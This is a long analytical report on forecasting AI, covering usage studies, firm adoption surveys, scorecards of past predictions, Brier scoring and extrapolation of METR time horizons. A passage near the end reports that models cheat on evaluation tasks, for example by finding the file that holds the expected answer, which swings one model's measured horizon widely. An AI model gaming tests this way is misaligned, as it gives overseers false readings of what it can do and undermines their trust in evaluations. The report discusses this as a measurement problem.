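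Laboratories' safety commitments still have some value, although *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some observers concluded they are worth nothing. Anthropic still applies the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it activated in May 2025, which it describes as having come at reasonable cost. A developer that drops a pledge to pause can also still pause, as the delayed training shows. California and New York have passed laws that make large developers publish a safety framework, so such documents will very probably exist in 2030. Their contents are much less certain, because Anthropic alone has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. A forecaster should give a voluntary pledge good odds while it is easy to keep, and lower them sharply as the event that would trigger it comes closer.

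### What people do with the products

OpenAI researchers and academic economists produced the largest published study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). They sampled about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and mid-2025. A language model sorted the messages by purpose, so no researcher read them. The sample covered adults on personal plans and left out business accounts and software that sends requests to the model directly.

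Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages connected with paid work fell from 47 to 27 per cent, even though the number of such messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. Other messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1.9 billion a day. Most of the shift in shares came from existing users changing what they asked for, rather than from new users with different habits.

Users' purposes also changed quickly. Over about a year, writing fell from 36 to 24 per cent of messages, searching for information rose from 14 to 24 per cent, and technical help fell from 12 to 5 per cent. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and advice on health or fitness, stayed near 29 per cent and became the largest category. Only about 4 per cent of messages were about programming.

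Anthropic's Economic Index shows a very different pattern of use. Its researchers also use a model to sort roughly a million conversations for each edition and match them to tasks in the US government's catalogue of occupations. In the first edition, of February 2025, 37 per cent of conversations involved computing and mathematics, mostly programming. People therefore use the same kind of technology for different purposes in the two products, and neither company's users represent everyone who uses AI.

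The index also records whether people hand a task over to the model or work through it together. They handed it over in 43 per cent of conversations in the first edition and 49 per cent in August 2025, when delegation was slightly more common than working together. The share fell back to 45 per cent in November 2025, which a forecast of steadily growing delegation would have missed. In the next edition, with data from February 2026, the largest change was in personal use, which rose from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations in three months. Some of these shifts may reflect new features, school terms or changes in who signs up.

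Businesses that connect Claude to their own software behave differently from chat users, delegating 77 per cent of tasks in August 2025. They also account for more of Anthropic's revenue than one would guess from the chat logs. AI developers usually charge these customers by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. If people asked 900 chat questions of 1,000 tokens each and ran ten programming jobs of a million tokens each, programming would make up about 1 per cent of the conversations but 92 per cent of the tokens. Forecasters therefore have to decide whether to count conversations, people, tokens or money before they predict what AI will mainly be used for.

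Both companies choose what to release, and nobody outside can re-sort the conversations to check.

### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the most useful survey of business adoption, which samples about 1.2 million firms and produces new figures every two weeks. The bureau first asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in autumn 2025. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, so a bakery that used a chatbot to write its adverts would now count. With the new wording, the share was about 18 per cent at first and about 22 per cent eight months later.

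A chart that joins the two series shows adoption more than doubling in less than a year, from 10 to 22 per cent. Of that 12-point rise, about 8 points came from the change in the question's wording and 4 from more firms using AI. Extending the line makes the error larger. The joined series grew from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 22 in July 2026, a factor of about 1.88 a year, and two more years at that rate would bring it to 77 per cent by July 2028. The new series alone grew by a factor of 1.35 a year, which would bring it to 40 per cent, so the change in wording nearly doubles the forecast.

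| Method | Adoption in July 2028 |
|---|---|
| Join both series as they stand | 77 per cent |
| Multiply the old series by 1.8, then join | 51 per cent |
| Use the new series only | 40 per cent |

The middle method raises the old figures so that the two series meet in November 2025. It assumes that the broader question would have raised the 2023 figure in the same proportion, but nobody asked it in 2023. The last method avoids that assumption but depends on eight months of data, and rounding alone could put its result anywhere from about 35 to 47 per cent. None of the three allows for growth slowing once the firms most eager to use AI have adopted it. A forecaster should start from the new series, use a wide range, and check the adjusted series for signs that growth may be faster.

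Surveys of large firms give much higher figures. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, around the time the Census Bureau found 18 per cent. McKinsey surveys managers, many of them in large companies, and they can answer yes even if only one team uses AI. The Census Bureau gives a three-person plumbing business the same weight as a national supermarket chain. McKinsey's figures were much lower on stricter questions, with 23 per cent of respondents saying their organisation was scaling up AI agents and 39 per cent saying AI had affected its operating profit at all.

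Sales records don't depend on what a manager counts as use. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months, according to Financial Express. But a company with $20 billion in revenue can spend that much on one team's trial. The budget official needs to forecast AI's effect on output by 2035. For that, the share of work that firms do with AI matters more than the share of firms that have tried it, and none of these figures measures the share of work.

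### Following the money or the users

Many analysts consider commercial aims the easiest to forecast, because companies have to earn money and publish how they do it. There is good evidence for this. In December 2025 Amodei said that perhaps the most likely outcome was that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. On those figures Amodei was right, although Axios had reported in September that OpenAI was close to $70 billion.

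Even when we know a company wants revenue, it is hard to predict how much it will get. Prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, and a month later some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion. These buyers had money at stake and, by then, audited accounts to work from.

Others think general-purpose products have the least predictable uses, because customers work out what they are for after buying them. The sociologist Claude Fischer showed in *America Calling* (1992) that American telephone companies spent decades selling the telephone for business and practical errands, and discouraged idle conversation. They did not begin to advertise it for keeping in touch with friends until the 1920s. ChatGPT's users have changed its purpose faster. Most pay nothing, and they use it mostly outside work, though many investors valued it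 as an office tool.

OpenAI then changed its business to suit its users. In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a last resort, but in early 2026 the company began showing adverts to American users on its free and cheapest plans. The profit motive made it likely that OpenAI would try to earn money from those users, but only their habits indicated how. Revenue is probably the better guide over one or two years, since contracts and prices change slowly, but over ten years users have time to change what the companies sell.

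A forecaster could reasonably give an 85 per cent chance that in 2028 Anthropic will still earn most of its revenue from customers who pay by use. She should be far less confident about the most common purpose of ChatGPT messages in 2035. Writing was the most common purpose in mid-2024 but not a year later, and the most common one in 2035 may be one that the researchers' categories don't yet include.

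## Checking how earlier forecasts turned out

Before a forecaster assigns a probability of 85 per cent to a claim, she should find out how accurate similar forecasts have been. Their record gives her a base rate for her own forecast and shows how far such forecasts tend to miss and in which direction. If well-informed people who forecast AI companies' revenue a year ahead were wrong by a factor of two, she should not publish a revenue forecast with a range of plus or minus 10 per cent.

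Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts, so nobody can check how reliable its probabilities are. The forecasts that have failed are also a biased sample, because until AGI arrives only dates that were too early can fail. Suppose that in 2000 one researcher predicted AGI would arrive in 2020 and another predicted 2100, and that it arrives in 2040. The first forecast will have been 20 years too early and the second 60 years too late, but in 2026 only the first looks wrong. Any list of expired dates will therefore make the field look too optimistic, whatever most of its members believed.

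Forecasters score earlier predictions on smaller questions whose answers are now known, such as test results and sales. The scores show whether people understood the pace of change so far, but not whether the same pace will lead to AGI.

### Early dates for human-level AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

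Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Just over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because experts do best when they soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI usually don't. They also tested the theory that researchers expect AI just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

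Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from misreading a spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they mistook a column recording whether a prediction relied on someone's authority for one recording whether the person was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation, 54 per cent of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away therefore describes people who chose to work on AGI better than it describes the wider field.

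People who announce dates in public may also be unusually optimistic. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted that whole survey as one prediction in their data. The early promises failed, but they are weak evidence that most researchers believed them.

### Benchmark contests since 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt (2022) reports the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9 per cent when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, and the result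 was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57 per cent and the result was about 68 per cent. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in video, and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the software.

The MATH figure is partly due to luck, since researchers released the record-breaking result on the day of the deadline. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had paid another forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the range. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score above 50.3 per cent by then, and AI reached that score four years early.

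A year later, some forecasters had learned from this. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the MATH and MMLU results both fell well within the ranges that he and Metaculus users had forecast. Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MMLU were again far too low. Steinhardt ranked AI experts above superforecasters, but he was also judging his own performance and used only two tests.

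The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader tournament in 2022, on nuclear war, pandemics and climate as well as AI. According to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of the questions had closed by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill evidently did not make up for knowing less about AI.

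Forecasters who already expected fast progress predicted AI test scores more accurately. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most respondents found the survey through an AI newsletter and its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
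| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

The forecasters were close on mathematics, too high on software and too low on hacking. Their largest errors were on measures outside the laboratory. The companies' revenue was nearly double the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave forecasters a starting figure that was several months old. Even with a current figure and the two- to threefold annual growth that many assumed, they would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

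### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, has produced the most recent evidence. Benjamin Todd, a panel member and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with the outcomes up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
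| FrontierMath | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026, 97 per cent in 2030 | 40 per cent at the end of 2025, 94 per cent in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
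| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |

Todd expected more than most of the panel did on the first two measures, so the typical panelist missed by even more. He counts three of his five forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies combined by the end of 2026 may still prove too optimistic.

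Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how quickly low scores could rise. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months, a forecaster who expects another 2 points every six months will predict 12 per cent after two more years, while one who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 64 per cent. Scores can't keep doubling as they near 100 per cent, but doubling is often the better guess while they are low.

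The five rows are less independent than they look, because better models raise scores in both mathematics and programming and probably help sales too. One wrong assumption about the trend could therefore account for most of the misses. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he belongs to a community that has long expected fast progress.

The largest apparent miss is in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance of this by December 2027. By October 2026 OpenAI had claimed a Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of other new results. It is too early to score these forecasts, because mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof and Todd expects that doing so could take several years.

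Even a confirmed proof would not show that the researchers' forecast was unreasonable. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 5 per cent chance of one by the end of 2026, and events that unlikely do happen. But a forecaster who has also seen the MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro results has good reason to think the researchers' odds were too low.

### How AI 2027 is doing

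*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes the course of AI month by month. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming in March 2027 and then speed up its research until the systems far surpass people. Because the scenario contains many numbers, people can compare it with events as its dates pass.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's predictions for 2025. For each measure, it estimated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50 per cent means half as fast. It concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories of prediction. The median over individual predictions was 84 per cent, but the group gave this less weight because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

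The choice of average affects the dates considerably. The forecast put full automation of programming in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 84 per cent, it would arrive in about July 2027. The project's own estimates are later than these dates, because it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

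The individual grades vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of programming task that AI could complete was either on schedule or a third slower, depending on whether the scorer uses the project's model or a graph the project published with an error. The grade for how much AI speeds up research was low mainly because the forecasters had since revised their estimate of the starting point. The scenario also predicted that OpenBrain would lead its rivals by three to nine months, but the project puts the real lead among American companies at two months or less.

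Later in 2026 AI Futures Project re-evaluated the predictions in *AI 2027* and estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But its boldest claims are about 2027, when it predicts that AI systems will start improving themselves quickly, and its accuracy about 2025 and 2026 is only weak evidence that this will happen.

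Another bold forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that models anyone can download would fade, was about what companies and governments would do rather than what the technology could do.

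### Radiologists, robotaxis and office agents

Forecasts of AI's effect on particular jobs, by contrast, have often predicted too much change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. By then software could match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting particular signs of disease. But radiologists also choose which scans to make, advise other doctors and answer for mistakes, and Hinton's forecast did not account for this work.

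Ford promised in 2016 to have fully driverless cars in a commercial ride service by 2021. Argo AI, the company it backed to build them, closed in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo had carried members of the public without a driver in part of Phoenix since 2020. Driverless cars therefore arrived roughly when the optimists said they would, but only on streets Waymo had prepared for, and they spread slowly from there.

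In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Programmers adopted them. According to AI Futures Project, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September, but agents for everyday errands struggled to find users. Altman set no threshold for "materially", so he could claim success, though a reader who took him to mean most offices would disagree.

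### What survives the objections

Many forecasters conclude from this that people have recently underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how fast it changes the economy and institutions. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar pattern in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

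People may remember spectacular misses and forget forecasts that were about right, so it is better to check complete sets of questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones that 352 AI experts had dated in 2016, and concluded that overall the experts had got the pace "just right". AI had learned to write school essays but not to fold laundry. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament are also complete sets, and in both, forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics and exams. The recent underestimation is therefore not a general rule about AI, but applies mainly to language, mathematics and programming, and to forecasts made since about 2021.

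The objection that only easily measured abilities get scored is harder to answer. Benchmark designers prefer questions whose answers a computer can check, and developers can train models on the same kind of question. Progress was slower on altered images and on laundry. Nobody has forecasts and results to compare for work such as negotiating a contract or running a hospital ward, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that AI will improve at it as fast as at mathematics.

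The evidence for the economic half of the lesson is even weaker. Hinton, Ford and Musk are memorable cases, and two of them had products to sell. When panels answered a fixed set of questions, they overestimated public concern. They underestimated the share of work done with AI's help and AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Todd writes that most panelists expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The budget official should therefore hesitate to discount every economic forecast.

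### Scoring two forecasters

The choice of questions can also decide which forecaster looks better. Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

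Imagine two people at the start of 2025. A thinks everything about AI will move fast, and B is sceptical. The outcomes below come from the Epoch AI survey, and the probabilities are invented.

| By the end of 2025 | Outcome | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores at least 35 per cent on FrontierMath | Yes | 90 per cent | 0.01 | 60 per cent | 0.16 |
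| Three leading companies' annualised revenue passes $25 billion | Yes | 60 per cent | 0.16 | 30 per cent | 0.49 |
| At least 1 per cent of Americans name technology as the main problem | No | 70 per cent | 0.49 | 20 per cent | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.22 | | 0.23 |

A and B have almost equal average scores. The result would be different if the question on public concern were replaced with another benchmark question, whether AI would score above 60 per cent on OSWorld. It did, and if A had given this an 80 per cent chance and B 40 per cent, their averages would be 0.07 and 0.34, and A would look like a far better forecaster. A contest made up mostly of benchmark questions rewards people who expect fast progress, and is a poor test of their judgement on anything else.

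Three questions are also far too few to compare A and B reliably. Even if A's original probabilities were exactly right and the three outcomes were independent, B would still get the better score about one time in six.

### From short questions to long ones

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10 per cent chance, about 10 of them will happen. Checking calibration takes many questions whose outcomes are known. With 100 of them, a scorer could usually tell a true rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but with ten she could not. Forecasters can fairly quickly collect 100 such questions about AI one year ahead. Nobody can yet do the same for ten-year questions asked in the period of large language models, because that period has not lasted ten years.

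Evidence from other subjects suggests that expertise helps long-range forecasts on some topics more than others. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* scored judgements that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. AI experts have beaten superforecasters on several short-range questions about AI, which is a modest reason to expect their longer-range forecasts to hold up better too.

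Technology forecasts in general are less accurate the further ahead they reach. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event came between 2014 and 2026. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would.

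Military technology looks much more predictable in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The two US Army researchers took 81 statements about 2020 from works written in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller. Ten senior army scientists, each covering only the fields they knew, scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, giving more weight to the most knowledgeable judges. The overall score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. An earlier study by Richard Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, with about 80 per cent correct for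 computers and communications and less than half for other fields.

The difference between 0.76 and 14 per cent comes largely from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in any developed country had a tested prototype, offered it for sale or used it even experimentally, however early it arrived. Their score therefore measures capability, not whether armies bought the equipment or whether it won battles. They left out forecasts too vague to judge and rewrote cautious ones, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Their list also includes two pairs of contradictory statements about lasers and electromagnetic guns. At least one statement in each pair had to be wrong, which lowered the score for weapons without showing that weapons are harder to predict.

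In 2025, Kott and Perconti told NATO planners in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* that the accuracy of such forecasts is "76% or better". This is somewhat encouraging for an army deciding which research to fund, particularly in sensors and software. But Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that nobody had forecast, which they call perhaps the most serious limit of their study. A list of military AI systems expected by 2045 could therefore score 76% by the same rules and still omit a system that decides a war.

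## Projecting AI capability from trends

Fye and colleagues found quantitative methods best for predicting when something will happen, and the simplest of these is to extend a trend. The forecaster picks a measure of AI capability, decides how far back to start, fits a line to the results since then, extends it to the level she cares about, and estimates how wrong the resulting date could be. Most of the error comes from these choices, since the arithmetic is easy.

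### Two measures of ability

METR, which ran the trial where programmers misjudged their own speed, publishes the best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

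METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

> odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)^k

The exponent k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the 50 per cent horizon, the odds of success are even whatever k is. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the model reaches it on tasks about a quarter as long as its 50 per cent horizon, so k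 is about 1 and the odds double each time the task length halves. On this curve the model would succeed 95 per cent of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. For example, if 2 per cent of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98 per cent.

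Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from many published tests. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. Some models took both the easy tests given to old models and the hard ones given to new models, so Epoch can put GPT-4 and a 2026 model on one scale. Genewein and colleagues call this "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound basis for extrapolation. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a model with 165 points isn't 10 per cent more able than GPT-5, just as 22 degrees isn't 10 per cent warmer than 20.

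Index points are of little use to a planner until someone converts them into a measure of the work AI can do. By Naam's rule of thumb, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon among the models METR had measured. Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Under Naam's rule, these rates imply that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months on Epoch's index and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's. This is only a partial check on METR's trend, because the rule comes from METR's measurements.

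### How far back to look

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time was 196 days over the full series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In March METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20 per cent, so 89 days is probably a little too short. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months.

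A short window makes sense if the process behind the trend has changed, and there is a good argument that it has. Around 2024 developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. But some of the gain from this change may be temporary. If a developer starts by using 1 per cent of its training computation for reinforcement learning and raises the share tenfold each year, the share reaches 100 per cent after two years. After that, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training computation.

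A short window also gives more weight to the newest measurements, which are the noisiest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best model could do tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace was real. In March, METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. By then Cotra, who had joined METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its data could barely rule out that the model was no better than the last one. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

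Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By the figures Lee quotes, models crossed most of this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was at 40. A trend line fitted to those years may overstate how fast AI will progress on longer tasks.

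Errors in the human working times affect the doubling time less than the choice of window does, which changes it by a factor of 2.2. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time. Four months is a reasonable central value, with 89 days as the fast case and 196 days as the slow case.

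### From two days of work to a year

Sixteen hours is two working days. Going from there to a work-month, about 167 hours, takes about 3.4 doublings, and going to a work-year, about 2,000 hours, takes about 7. The table multiplies these numbers by each doubling time and counts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
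| Work-month | 10 months (January 2027) | 14 months (May 2027) | 22 months (January 2028) |
| Work-year | 20 months (November 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |

The starting value is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. A forecaster who wants a system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would start from 4 hours instead of 16. The next table changes one choice at a time and leaves the others at 16 hours, 50 per cent and four months.

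| Choice | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 | 28 |
| Starting value of 55 or 8.5 hours | 6 or 17 | 21 or 32 |
| Success rate of 80 per cent | 22 | 36 |
| Doubling time of 89 or 196 days | 10 or 22 | 20 or 45 |

For the work-month date, the starting value and the doubling time matter about equally, with spreads of 11 and 12 months. For the work-year date, the doubling time matters more than twice as much, because an error in the starting value shifts every later date by the same number of months, while an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling. Beyond about three doublings, a forecaster should spend most of her effort on estimating the doubling time. Requiring 80 per cent success delays both dates by 8 months, or by 10 if the 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours, which is Todd's figure.

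Errors in the starting value and the rate also tend to go together. If Mythos Preview could manage only 8.5 hours, the recent trend was slower than it looked. The forecaster should therefore combine the slow rate with the low starting value, and the fast rate with the high one, which puts the work-year between June 2027 and June 2030. This range assumes that the trend continues. If she thinks the range would be right nine times in ten under a continuing trend, and gives the trend a 70 per cent chance of continuing, she should give the range about a 63 per cent chance of being right, plus the chance that the trend breaks and the work-year still falls within the range.

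AI progress could turn out faster or slower than the trend. METR's published conclusion was that progress at Anthropic is already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to AI's help, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). However, METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

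### Where the measure gives out

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the worked example starts where the evidence becomes weak. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. With few long tasks, one result can change the estimate a lot. For example, if an estimate rests on six 32-hour tasks and k equals 1, a model that solves three has a horizon of 32 hours, but if it solves one more, its odds of success are 2 to 1 and its horizon is 64 hours.

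How evaluators count cheating can matter even more. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing the work, for example by finding the file that holds the expected answer. In June 2026 METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating. The gap between the lowest and highest figures equals more than 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time, and is wider than the whole interval for Mythos Preview.

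METR can write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive and slow. At $150 an hour, paying three people to attempt each of 50 month-long tasks would cost about $3.8 million. The same number of year-long tasks would cost $45 million. By the time anyone finished one, a horizon that doubles every four months would have grown eightfold. METR will therefore have to rely increasingly on estimates of how long a task would take a person.

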